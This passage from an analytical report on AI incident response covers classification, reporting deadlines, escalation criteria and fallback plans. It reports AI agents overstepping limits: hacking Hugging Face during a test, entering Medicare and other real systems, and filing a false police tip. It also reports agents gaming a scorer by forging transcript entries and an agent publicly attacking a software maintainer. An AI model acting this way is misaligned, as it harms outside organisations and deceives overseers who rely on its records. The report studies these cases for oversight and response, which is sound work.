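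The break-in therefore fits several labels. NIST's workshop slides in May counted reward hacking as a malfunction. Under the agencies' October definition, the break-in was a control incident, and for Hugging Face it was an ordinary cybersecurity incident. It was probably not loss of control in the strict sense, since Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July and OpenAI began shutting down the test a week later. Loss of control would have been harder to rule out on 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems.

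### The Irregular tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its records of more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). On 30 July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes three cases in which a Claude model entered a real organisation's systems.

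Irregular, an outside firm, ran the test environment, and Anthropic set the targets. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the companies had left the machines online. One fictional target also shared its name with a real website. Neither company knew about the internet connection until extra monitoring revealed it, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

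Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Meta and OpenAI also reached external organisations during tests with Irregular. The developers blamed a misconfiguration. Irregular denied that there had been a "sandbox escape", which seems fair because the models did not have to break through anything to get online.

ComplexDiscovery, which covers legal technology, contrasts escapes with a case at Britain's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to influence the maintainers of real open-source software. The institute said that the attempts failed and that no model left its sandbox. Stronger containment would have prevented the Irregular incidents, but it would not have stopped a model from misbehaving inside its sandbox.

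The OECD's online monitor of AI incidents has already classified these events in different ways. Its explanations are AI-generated and do not represent the OECD's official views. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) describes a malfunction due to the misconfigured tests. *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), which covers overlapping events, attributes the harm to the systems' "use" in testing.

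Both explanations are defensible. The models attacked a company because Anthropic told them to, and the company was real because of a human error. But a careful human tester who reached a live website during a supposed simulation might have stopped to ask, so the models' judgement may need fixing as well as the network settings.

Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed the intrusion, according to BTW Media, so they could not have classified it as misuse, malfunction or loss of control. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that Anthropic later found a fourth case, in August, that dated from January.

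### The 2025 espionage campaign

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, describes a case in which people were clearly in charge. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and investigated for about ten days, closing accounts and notifying victims as it went. It concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against roughly 30 organisations and had succeeded against a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

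Several security researchers doubted parts of Anthropic's account. Kevin Beaumont, for example, criticised the company for publishing no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other security teams look for the same intruder. Without them, outsiders could not check the link to China or the estimate of how much work the model did. Anthropic also sells AI for cyber defence, so it benefits if people think that AI attacks are formidable. It reported that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, which weakens the claim of autonomy a little.

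If the doubters are right, people did more of the hacking themselves and the model was closer to an ordinary tool, but the incident would still be misuse. The doubts matter more for deciding whom to blame and how urgently other organisations should prepare for similar attacks.

According to Anthropic, the hackers told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security company on defensive tests. In the Irregular incidents, the models also received instructions for a security test and then entered a real organisation's systems. An investigator who had only the model's side of the exchange might struggle to tell the espionage from the configuration error. They would also need to know who held the account and what the tester thought the machine was connected to, neither of which is in the transcript.

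### Why the evidence is hard to obtain

AI incidents are hard to reproduce, as NIST's workshop participants had warned, partly because language models usually generate text with some randomness. Reproduction was harder at OpenAI because hundreds of agents were influencing one another.

METR's team could not question the main model either, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access. Containing the model this way was a reasonable precaution, but it made the model's behaviour harder to explain.

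Developers and their suppliers hold most of the records. METR's team had unusually good access, receiving about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, which it estimated covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. METR and OpenAI agreed on the questions, most of which resembled ones METR had already published. But OpenAI chose the dates covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR stood by its conclusions and said that any removal important to them was disclosed in the report. The investigation's scope did not include how the behaviour arose in training.

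A government investigator might not have to accept a company's terms. In September 2026, Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill to create a five-member federal board that would investigate major cybersecurity incidents and new risks from AI, according to ExecutiveGov. The board would not be a regulator, and its usefulness would depend largely on whether it could obtain records that a company wanted to withhold.

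The agents had also worked out how to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained such false entries. METR found only small, obvious tests of the technique, and the agents seem to have been trying to fool the scorer rather than people. METR could not rule out subtler changes it had missed.

Motive is even harder to establish, because the main evidence is the model's own written reasoning. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested how complete such reasoning is by slipping hints into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, used a hint, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may differ, but logged reasoning is better treated as a fallible account than as a record of what happened inside the model. A model's explanation after the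 event deserves even less trust.

There were also too many records for METR's team to read them all, so it had AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading, although GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models in the attack. These AI analysts made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

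Hugging Face also relied on AI, but for the simpler job of reconstructing events. Commercial models refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company used an open-weight model on its own computers. This let it work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. AI tools may therefore be able to establish quickly what happened, but investigators should distrust the tools' conclusions about why it happened.

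According to the news site The Decoder, METR thinks a complete investigation, including finding out which parts of training produced the behaviour, could take weeks or months. A narrower investigation could establish sooner which models took part and under what conditions.

### Choosing a guide before knowing the cause

The US agencies wrote their October practices for "uninstructed" actions, so a company can't be sure they apply until it has ruled out instructions from both itself and an outside attacker. But the practices also explain which evidence to keep for an investigation, so a company that waits to determine the cause before reading them may already have lost the evidence it needs to do so.

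This is less of a problem for an AI laboratory because it knows it is running a test. When OpenAI investigated the alert of 19 July, its staff could connect it to ExploitGym without knowing what the agents were trying to achieve. But knowing the setting can also reassure people too much. In June, responders had correctly linked suspicious activity to the same test, and the run continued.

The circularity is more serious for a company that merely uses an agent. If its agent emails a customer database to a stranger, staff might need records from the model's provider to tell whether an attacker, an employee or the agent itself caused it. Meanwhile, they have to decide whether to treat it as an attack, misuse or a control incident, for which NIST is planning separate guidance.

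When the cause is unclear, responders can classify an incident provisionally by its observed effects, as a fire crew does with an unidentified cargo. Staff would record "customer data leaving the company through an AI agent, cause unknown" and begin responding on that basis. Hugging Face did roughly this, and its wrong guess about the intruder did little harm. Provisional labels need a fixed time for review, however, because early explanations can spread. News reports repeated the story of the stolen answers for about a month before METR corrected it.

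Responders also can't classify an incident by its effects if nobody notices them. The organisations that didn't notice Claude entering their systems had nothing to classify. Incidents with similar effects can also pose different dangers, since copied files might be the end of an incident or preparation for a larger one.

Responders can instead presume that an alert is real until evidence shows otherwise. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause any activity that triggers one of its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff have to judge whether the alert is real, but not whether an attacker, a bug or the agent's own plan caused it. This suits research tests, which can usually wait, but a hospital that paused its scheduling system after every serious alert might harm patients when the alert was false.

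Responders may do better to separate their decisions than to look for a single early label. To stop an AI system, they need to know which system it is and who can switch it off, which they may learn within days or even minutes. They need to know who directed it before they accuse anyone, and why it misbehaved before they trust a repair. A guide organised around these decisions could apply from the first alert, and staff could turn to its sections on misuse or malfunction as evidence comes in. They would still have to preserve evidence for every possible cause from the start, which is expensive and adds to the privacy risks of keeping records.

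### Six mechanisms of harm

Hoffmann (2025) argues in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), that a single approach to preventing AI harm will fall short. She identified six ways in which harm came about, using more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news reports, and then checked them against a random sample of 200 incidents.

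| Mechanism | What goes wrong | An example from the report |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds a system to do harm | Apps that make fake intimate images of real people |
| AI misuse | A user turns a system to harm against its developer's wishes | State-sponsored hackers using ChatGPT for phishing |
| Attacks on AI systems | An attacker interferes with the system | Prompts that get round a chatbot's safeguards |
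| AI failures | The system makes errors or gives biased results | An Arkansas algorithm that wrongly cut home care for disabled people |
| Failures of human oversight | People fail to catch or overrule a bad output | Reviewers who accepted a flawed test for cheating, after which Britain cancelled visas |
| Integration harm | A working system does damage in the wrong setting | Search engines that promoted vaccine misinformation |

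Her case for varied prevention is strong. Better security makes misuse and attacks harder, but it doesn't prevent harm from a search engine that works as its designers intended. Performance tests can catch a faulty algorithm but may not stop reviewers from trusting algorithms too much. News coverage probably distorts how often each mechanism appears in the database, but her argument doesn't depend on those proportions.

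Hoffmann says that several mechanisms can operate at once and that intent is a spectrum, with negligence and recklessness between the extremes. Outsiders often can't tell harm by design from misuse because they can't see which model a harmful product uses. The incidents of 2026 are also hard to classify. The Hugging Face break-in combined an AI failure with a failure of human oversight. The Irregular tests look most like integration harm, since the models did roughly what Anthropic had asked in a setting it had misjudged. None of the six mechanisms specifically covers an agent that breaks its operator's limits.

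Most of the remedies Hoffmann proposes are preventive. Her claim that mitigation needs "an equally diverse response strategy" could be read as covering emergencies too, but her argument is weaker for consequence management. In the British case, voice-recognition software flagged 97% of recordings of an English test as suspicious, and reviewers declared more than half of those tests invalid. The people facing deportation needed the government to stop and reconsider their cases, and they would have needed the same if a hacker had tampered with the software.

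One of her own remedies already works across different causes of harm. For AI failures, she recommends that organisations using AI let people appeal its decisions to a human reviewer. This would also help someone whose application an attacker had sabotaged, or whose case an overworked official had approved without reading.

Her conclusion applies better to source control. For example, a developer who built a product to do harm won't cooperate, so the authorities may need a court order. With integration harm, the system is working correctly and may never set off an alarm. Somebody has to decide to stop using a product that does what its makers promised, and an incident-response team may lack the authority to decide that.

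## How fast must the alarm be raised, and can one set of triggers serve?

An AI agent can do damage in minutes that its developer may not notice for months. In several incidents in 2026, the delay was in discovering the problem, and an automatic shutdown cannot help until a person or a system has detected it. Other harms, such as psychological harm among a chatbot's many users, build up gradually, so there is no obvious moment to raise the alarm.

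### Late discoveries

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. For one task, the model was supposed to use published statistics to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, but it found a way into the non-public part of Services Australia's Medicare statistics service. There it ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files of its own. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI confirms that its models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation and apologises for its response. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of that statement, adds that OpenAI found no evidence of access to anyone's medical records.

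Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the breach happened on 18 June, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. OpenAI discovered it in mid-August, while reviewing old test runs after the Hugging Face break-in, and emailed Services Australia on 10 September. OpenAI took about eight weeks to notice the breach and nearly four more to report it.

More time passed inside the Australian government. OpenAI had written to a public mailbox, and Services Australia did not report the breach to the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cybersecurity, until 15 September. Prime Minister Albanese's office heard about it the following weekend. Australia's own systems had also failed to detect the intrusion, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese promised investigators would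 look into why.

The Philadelphia case followed a similar course. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July it filled in a police form about an unsolved murder, claiming to recall someone "matching the description". Anthropic found the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and police say the company told them on 7 October. Anthropic says it did so on 8 October, after completing technical checks, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026). The company's report and the police statement, both quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, otherwise agree on the main facts.

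The tip did little harm because a spam filter caught it and no homicide detective received it. The police still called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Google was slow too, taking roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, according to TechRadar.

A monitor that looked only for broken rules might have missed the Philadelphia tip. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. Flagging every form sent to a real organisation would have caught the tip that night, but somebody would also have had to check many harmless forms.

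### Why a reporting deadline is not an alarm

California, New York and the European Union set time limits for reporting AI incidents. The table compares them with the much shorter limit for American nuclear power plants.

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Time limit | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police if the danger is imminent |
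| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | 72 hours | State authorities |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Pending | 15 days in most cases, 10 after a death, 2 after serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National regulators |
| EU Code of Practice, for the most capable general-purpose models | Voluntary, as one way to comply with the AI Act | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 or 15 for other harms | The EU's AI Office |
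| US rule for nuclear power plants | Long established | 15 minutes after declaring an emergency | State and local governments |

The AI Act requires only that developers of the most capable general-purpose models report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets the number of days. Zhang and colleagues point out that the Code also says reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which might make companies less likely to delay a report while they consult lawyers.

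All the AI deadlines depend on the developer recognising that something has happened. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes the 15-day limit in California's SB 53 as running from discovery. If that limit had applied to both cases, OpenAI would have missed it by roughly ten days, while Anthropic would have met it comfortably, even though it told the police 81 days after its model sent the tip. SB 53 probably covered neither incident, because nobody was hurt.

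An alarm also has to reach someone who can respond to the incident. Apart from California's rule on imminent danger, the AI deadlines in the table are for reports to regulators or other government offices. Those offices would then have to warn a hospital or police department whose systems an agent had reached. A company could also meet a deadline by emailing a mailbox that nobody reads over the weekend.

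On 9 October the Trump administration said it was now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties. That would help the victims directly, but Congress has passed no law to back the demand, and Ghaffary mentions no deadline in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

The nuclear rule is closer to an alarm because a second rule limits how long operators can take to declare an emergency. Each plant has a list of emergency action levels, such as particular instrument readings, at which operators declare an emergency. They must be able to assess the readings and make the declaration within 15 minutes of seeing that the plant has exceeded a level. They then have another 15 minutes to notify state and local governments. Many of the levels are readings or visible events, so operators can notify these governments before they know what went wrong.

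AI developers don't yet have a set of gauges comparable to a nuclear plant's. A plant also stays in one place, and its operators know which governments to call, while an AI agent may reach an organisation its developer has never heard of. But some readings would justify an alarm whatever the cause. If an agent in a supposedly sealed test contacts an outside computer, its developer can raise the alarm without knowing whether a criminal, a configuration error or the agent's own plan was responsible.

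### Testing eight criteria on ten incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tried out a single set of triggers on incidents with many different causes. They wanted to know which incidents should bring in other countries. They started with 27 possible considerations, drawn from AI regulation, incident databases and emergency rules in other fields, and arranged the ones they kept into eight criteria that assessors apply in order:

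1. **AI causation.** Did an AI system help to cause the incident, and how confident are the assessors?
2. **Scope.** Do existing rules exclude this kind of incident, as some do for military uses?
3. **Immediate escalation.** Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it? Any of these is enough, even if no harm has followed.
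4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, assessors judge them together.
5. **Harm.** Has a recognised type of harm occurred, and was it "severe" or "catastrophic", the top two of five levels?
6. **Spread.** Does containing the incident require international coordination?
7. **Irreversibility.** Will permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. **Near miss.** Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that could cause harm elsewhere?

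There are three possible results. "Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate their response, and "alert" means that they should share information or offer help. "Discard" means that no international response is necessary, though the police or a national regulator may still have a lot of work to do.

Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents, asking what evidence would have been available at different times. They also changed details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change. They classified five incidents as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard".

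| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign using Claude | Escalate | Immediate escalation |
| Sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok | Escalate | Many small harms with one root cause |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate | Many small harms with one root cause |
| Influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | A pattern of lasting harm across borders |
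| Websites planting Russian propaganda in AI training data | Escalate | A pattern of lasting harm across borders |
| Exposed database on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer | Alert | Limited harm, operator and model unknown |
| Alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | AI involvement not confirmed |
| Military targeting with AI | Discard | Outside the scope |
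| Alleged failure to warn about a future school shooter | Discard | AI did not cause the harm |

None of the eight criteria depends on whether anybody meant to do harm. Gomez and colleagues left intent out because responders rarely know it when they first assess an incident and don't need it to decide whether to escalate. The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations similarly require countries to report certain outbreaks whether the cause is natural or deliberate. This is the best argument in the paper for giving misuse, malfunction and loss of control a common set of triggers.

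In the deepfakes case, thousands of people acting independently used Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 images an hour. AI clearly contributed, so the incident passes the first criterion, and no exclusion applies at the second. It involves no weapons, leaked weights or loss of control, so it doesn't trigger immediate escalation. Each image alone might score only two or three out of five for severity. But the images share a root cause, so the fourth criterion lets assessors judge them as a group, and at the fifth they found the combined harm severe enough to escalate. The harm also crosses borders, which is relevant to the sixth criterion.

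When Gomez and colleagues applied the severity scale's written descriptions, neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm among chatbot users scored above level three in any category, because the scale has no good way to measure distress or loss of dignity. Both incidents scored level three in several categories, but the method has no rule for combining scores across categories. The decision to escalate them therefore relied on the assessors' judgement that the harm was severe, and other assessors might have left them at level three.

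### The agent that got only an alert, and the ricin plot

In the test's loss-of-control case, an AI coding agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its proposed change. The incident received only an alert, even though loss of developer control should trigger immediate escalation. Gomez and colleagues don't explain the result in detail, but nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model behind it. Assessors could not easily establish that a developer had lost control without knowing who the developer was. The confirmed harm also fell on one person, well short of level four.

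An alert seems about right for that incident. The maintainer had a nasty experience, but other governments did not need to coordinate a response. It was at most a control incident under the definitions used here, assuming nobody had told the agent to do it.

The paper applies this trigger unevenly. It reports that the espionage campaign met the conditions for immediate escalation, but the campaign doesn't clearly fit any of the three. The hackers neither stole Claude's weights nor asked it for a weapon of mass destruction. If criminals directing Claude counts as loss of control, then so does much ordinary misuse. A shared trigger needs a tighter definition, or two governments could apply it to the same incident and get different results.

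Indian authorities disrupted the alleged ricin plot before anyone carried it out. Nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, and the accused already knew some toxicology, so the assessors discarded the case at the first criterion. They did not reach the third criterion, under which help with a chemical or biological weapon would have triggered immediate escalation.

One drawback of asking about cause first is that the police may find a poison and a laptop long before they find out what the suspect asked a chatbot, while the AI company may have the conversation but know nothing about the poison. A suspicion that AI helped with a weapon could instead trigger a quick, confidential request to the company for its records before AI's role is clear, and a wider alert could wait for the answer.

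The school-shooting case shows another limit. OpenAI's internal systems had flagged a user's violent conversations, and the company allegedly failed to warn the authorities before he killed people at a school. The case was outside the criteria because the AI had been a possible means of detecting the danger, not a cause of it. Discarding it may be correct for a framework about harm that AI causes, but it means that a framework for raising alarms does not cover one of the ten cases in which someone allegedly failed to raise one.

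The evidence for these criteria is thin. Gomez and colleagues designed the framework, chose the incidents and judged the results, and they acknowledge that different assessors might reach different answers. The two propaganda cases also share an entry in the AI Incident Database. None of the ten incidents was an ordinary sudden malfunction, such as a hospital system starting to recommend the wrong doses. The test helps identify where a set of triggers can fail, but it is weaker evidence of how often one would succeed.

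### Four faults in the existing rules

Gomez and colleagues found the same weaknesses in the laws they examined. One is that developers often don't have to report an incident until harm is confirmed. If thieves copy a model's weights, the developer may see the theft at once but not know what the thieves do next. Whoever later suffers the harm may not know about the theft. Each could know only part of what makes the incident reportable, and neither would have a duty to report it.

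The second fault is that rules assess incidents one at a time. A developer could receive thousands of complaints about a chatbot encouraging delusions without any single complaint reaching the threshold. DORA, an EU regulation for financial firms, requires companies to combine computer incidents that have the same root cause, but neither SB 53 nor the AI Act puts a similar rule into practice.

Legal wording can also be hard to turn into a trigger. The AI Act includes among its serious incidents any infringement of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights. Before an engineer could monitor for that, somebody would have to list the duties and work out how a breach of each would appear in the company's data. DORA avoids much of this difficulty by using numerical thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours.

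The paper criticises SB 53 for the opposite problem, numerical thresholds that are too high: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The criticism is overstated because those figures belong to the law's definition of catastrophic risk, and Davis Wright Tremaine lists loss of control causing "death or bodily injury" as a separate reportable incident. A model that escapes its developer's control and injures one person would therefore be reportable.

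Gomez and colleagues refer throughout to section 1107, but the text on CounselStack shows that this section opens the Labor Code chapter on reports by employees. The developers' own reporting duty is elsewhere in the law. Gomez and colleagues are right, however, that most of SB 53's incident types require somebody to have been harmed, and they correctly identify an exception. A developer must report a model that uses deception to get around its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

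The last fault concerns harm with no clear start or end. About 500,000 people a week show risk factors for conditions such as psychosis or mania while using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI figures that the paper cites. With so many users in so many countries, the criteria for international spread are always met. Assessors could escalate every week, which would soon make escalation meaningless, or never escalate.

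Gomez and colleagues suggest that AI companies copy how banks handle fraud. Banks expect some fraud every month, so they set a tolerance and raise the alarm when losses exceed it. AI companies would first agree on what to count, because OpenAI and Anthropic currently measure different things. They would then monitor continuously, and finally set the level or rate of increase that requires a report. For example, a sudden rise after a model update could trigger an investigation even if no single conversation looked like an emergency.

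This is a sensible plan, but a tolerance can make an unacceptable amount of harm look normal if the first measurement is already too high. A regulator would therefore need to judge the starting level as well as any change from it. Developers hold nearly all the data, and most of what they have published so far is occasional research. This monitoring would have to run alongside alarms for sudden incidents, since a monthly average would not reveal a single agent entering a government server.

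### Triggers that fire before anyone is hurt

In *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a different kind of trigger. Before releasing a frontier model to the public, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. Any event that weakened one of the argument's claims would count as an incident.

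Suppose a developer claims that its model can't help an unskilled criminal break into a power company. A month after release, a researcher gets the model to provide that help in a harmless demonstration. No one has attacked a power company, but the demonstration weakens the developer's claim, so the developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at most. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, investigate, and require other developers to fix the same weakness.

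A trigger based on the failure of a developer's safety claim works for several causes. A claim about cyberattacks could fail because users found a way around the safeguards, because the safeguards broke, or because the model attacked someone without being instructed to. In each case the developer would already have written down what should not happen, which could avoid a long argument about whether the event was serious enough to report.

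The scheme has gaps. Ortega restricts it to threats to national security, so it would not cover an ordinary medical malfunction. He also limits it to systems in public use, which would exclude the experimental model that entered the Medicare service, although he says developers could write similar cases for internal use. A company that makes modest claims would have less to report than one that makes ambitious claims, unless a regulator sets the minimum claims.

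The 24-hour limit still starts at discovery, so it would have cut OpenAI's wait after mid-August from nearly four weeks to a day but would not have shortened the eight weeks before that. Ortega supports his proposal by comparing it with American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. The comparison gives good reasons to report before harm occurs, but nobody has tested whether AI companies could reliably identify weakened claims.

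Requiring reports only after harm has advantages, since courts and companies can usually agree that somebody has died, and there will be few false alarms. The EU's Code of Practice only partly takes this approach, because it sets a separate five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. Waiting for an injury makes little sense for stolen weights or help with a biological weapon, since by then the developer may be unable to limit the damage. For minor errors, requiring developers to report every suspicion to a government within a day would mostly produce paperwork.

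### The cost of false alarms

Neither Ortega's proposal nor the test by Gomez and colleagues measures false alarms. All ten incidents in the test were serious enough for somebody to have documented them. A rule that escalated everything would be useless in practice, but it would have caught every incident in the test that deserved escalation.

Anthropic's review of more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs found three real break-ins. A monitor that caught all three and wrongly flagged only one harmless run in a thousand would still raise about 141 false alarms, or 47 for each real incident. An AI laboratory could reasonably pause 141 test runs, but a national hotline with the same ratio would soon tire its staff.

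People who are used to false alarms may explain away a real one. After an alert in late June, OpenAI's staff let a test continue, and two weeks later agents broke into Hugging Face. A more sensitive monitor would not have helped, because the alert had already gone off.

Responders can tolerate more false alarms if the first response takes little effort and causes little disruption. American nuclear plants use four emergency classes. In the lowest, the plant tells local officials about an unusual event but doesn't ask the public to do anything. China's guidelines for AI providers also have four levels of severity. For AI, an engineer who saw a similar early sign might have to pause a test and call the developer's security team. The team would notify the affected organisation as soon as it had good reason to think an agent had reached that organisation's systems. A government would need stronger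 evidence before restricting a public model.

Triggers of this sort could work for misuse, malfunction and control incidents, since people can notice outside contact, missing files or a sudden rise in complaints before they know the cause. Their thresholds would still have to vary with the setting. For example, one unexplained message leaving a sealed test is alarming, but an AI office assistant may send hundreds of messages a day.

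Some signs are too ambiguous to report to the authorities automatically. If an AI company reported every violent conversation, it would expose novelists and frightened people to the police, who would struggle to find the few who intended to kill. A trained person could review the conversation first, within hours, and call the police if the threat seemed specific and credible. Reviewers will sometimes be wrong, so companies should record the calls they make and their reasons for not calling in other cases.

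The people who receive alarms also need a way to check them. The Philadelphia tip was a false alarm, and the police told Shore News Network (*AI Is Now Reporting Fake Murders in Philadelphia*) that a tip is "a lead to assess — not an established fact". An AI incident hotline could likewise accept uncertain reports early and check them before passing anything on.

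## Which protective actions work whatever the cause?

Only some of the actions that responders can take depend on the cause of an incident. Suppose staff at a city's water treatment works discover at 6 a.m. that almost no chlorine has gone into the supply since midnight, so the tap water may contain harmful bacteria. A criminal may have used an AI model to attack the works' control system. The AI controller that sets the chlorine dose may have misread a sensor. Or an agent that a developer was testing abroad may have escaped its operator's control and changed the settings without instructions from anyone.

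### One city's water, three possible causes

Most of the city's own work that morning would be the same in every case.

| Task | Criminal using a model | Error by the AI controller | Agent outside its operator's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public warning | Tell people to boil tap water | Same | Same |
| Alternative supply | Send tankers and bottled water, to hospitals first | Same | Same |
| Manual operation | Add chlorine by hand and test samples | Same | Same |
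| Source control | The AI provider closes the criminal's accounts, the works shuts out the intruder, and police look for the culprit | The works disconnects the controller, and its supplier withdraws the faulty version | The developer isolates the agent, revokes its credentials and checks for copies, and the works shuts it out |
| Return to normal | The works closes the route the attacker used | The supplier repairs and retests the controller | The developer confirms that no copy is running and finds out why the agent acted |

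The warning depends on what is wrong with the water. Boiling kills bacteria but leaves many chemicals in the water, so if the works had added too much of a treatment chemical, the city would have to tell people not to drink the water at all. Staff can find out what is wrong from a water sample, perhaps days before investigators know who or what changed the dose.

Manual operation is also common to all three cases, but typing a new dose into a screen may not be enough, because a criminal or an agent still inside the control system could control that machine. Working directly at the pumps and testing the water by hand would be safer. These precautions are unnecessary if the controller just misread a sensor, but they require only some extra labour, so staff can take them every time.

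The cause can still affect how much help the city gets. If twenty cities use the same faulty controller, the city's neighbours may need their tankers themselves, much as FEMA warned that mutual aid might fail in a pandemic. The controller's supplier therefore has to warn its other customers quickly, and the city's emergency managers need to know whom it has warned.

Choosing the wrong source control can make an incident worse. If the supplier withdrew its controller from all twenty cities because a criminal had attacked one of them, twenty works would have to switch to manual operation on the same day. While the cause is uncertain, the affected works can safely disconnect its own controller, keep the logs and call the supplier, as long as it has enough staff to run the plant by hand.

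### Evacuation

Evacuation moves people away from a danger in a particular place, but the escaped agent might be running on computers in several countries, and moving people away from a data centre would not make their tap water any safer. Bringing clean water to a city is also much easier than evacuating it.

The physical effects of an AI incident can still require evacuation. Some treatment works store chlorine as a pressurised gas. If the incident caused a leak, people downwind might have to leave or stay indoors with the windows shut. The fire service would need to know how much gas had escaped and which way the wind was blowing, and it could use the city's ordinary evacuation plan. It could also use that plan if an AI system caused a fire at a chemical plant or opened the gates of a dam.

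No known AI incident plan provides for evacuation, although a fuller search might find one that does. Gruetzemacher's proposed measures for containing an AI system act on data centres, networks, robots, factories and power supplies, and none involves moving people. But some could make evacuation necessary. He says natural gas supplies in cold countries could be especially vulnerable in winter. A city that lost its heating then might have to move elderly residents to warm shelters.

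An AI plan could therefore refer to the existing evacuation annex instead of including a new one. It might need to add a check for whether the failing AI system also runs the traffic signals, navigation apps or warning messages that evacuations depend on. If it does, the city needs another way to direct traffic and reach people.

### Moving services instead of people

For most AI incidents, the nearest equivalent to evacuation is moving a service's users to a fallback that doesn't depend on the AI system. A waterworks goes back to manual dosing, a hospital uses paper schedules, and a bank has staff review loan applications. The fallback will usually be slower, so managers need to decide in advance who gets served first.

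A fallback can look independent when it isn't. The works might buy a second controller from another company without knowing that both companies built their products on the same developer's model. If the developer withdraws the model, both controllers stop. Manual operation avoids this problem but needs staff who know how to run the plant, and they may forget how if the AI controller has run it without trouble for five years.

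*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) turns this concern into safety requirements. An organisation must not deploy an AI system in a way that creates "technical or operational dependencies" that prevent a safe rollback or emergency shutdown. If such a dependency appears anyway, the organisation must restore its ability to shut the system down before the system takes any more actions that affect safety. If the failure has already caused losses, responders should stop the system by other means, such as cutting its network connection or revoking its credentials, and remove the dependency before using the system again.

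The requirement to avoid dependencies is the most useful of these for the water works. The one to restore the ability to shut down before continuing is harder to follow, because if nobody can run the plant by hand, stopping the controller also stops the water. The works would have to keep using a controller it didn't fully trust while it brought in retired operators or borrowed staff from another city. An essential service therefore needs to prove that its fallback works before relying on AI.

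Gruetzemacher makes a related recommendation for circuit breakers, the automatic cut-offs he proposes for accidental loss of control. He wants the AI system to disconnect by default if its circuit breaker is compromised. This is sensible for a trading system, where a halt mostly costs money. At the water works, disconnection is safe only if a person or a simple machine takes over the dosing. He also counts losing the skills to manage without AI as a form of accidental loss of control. Practising with the fallback helps prevent this and also prepares people for shorter failures.

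### What the developer can do

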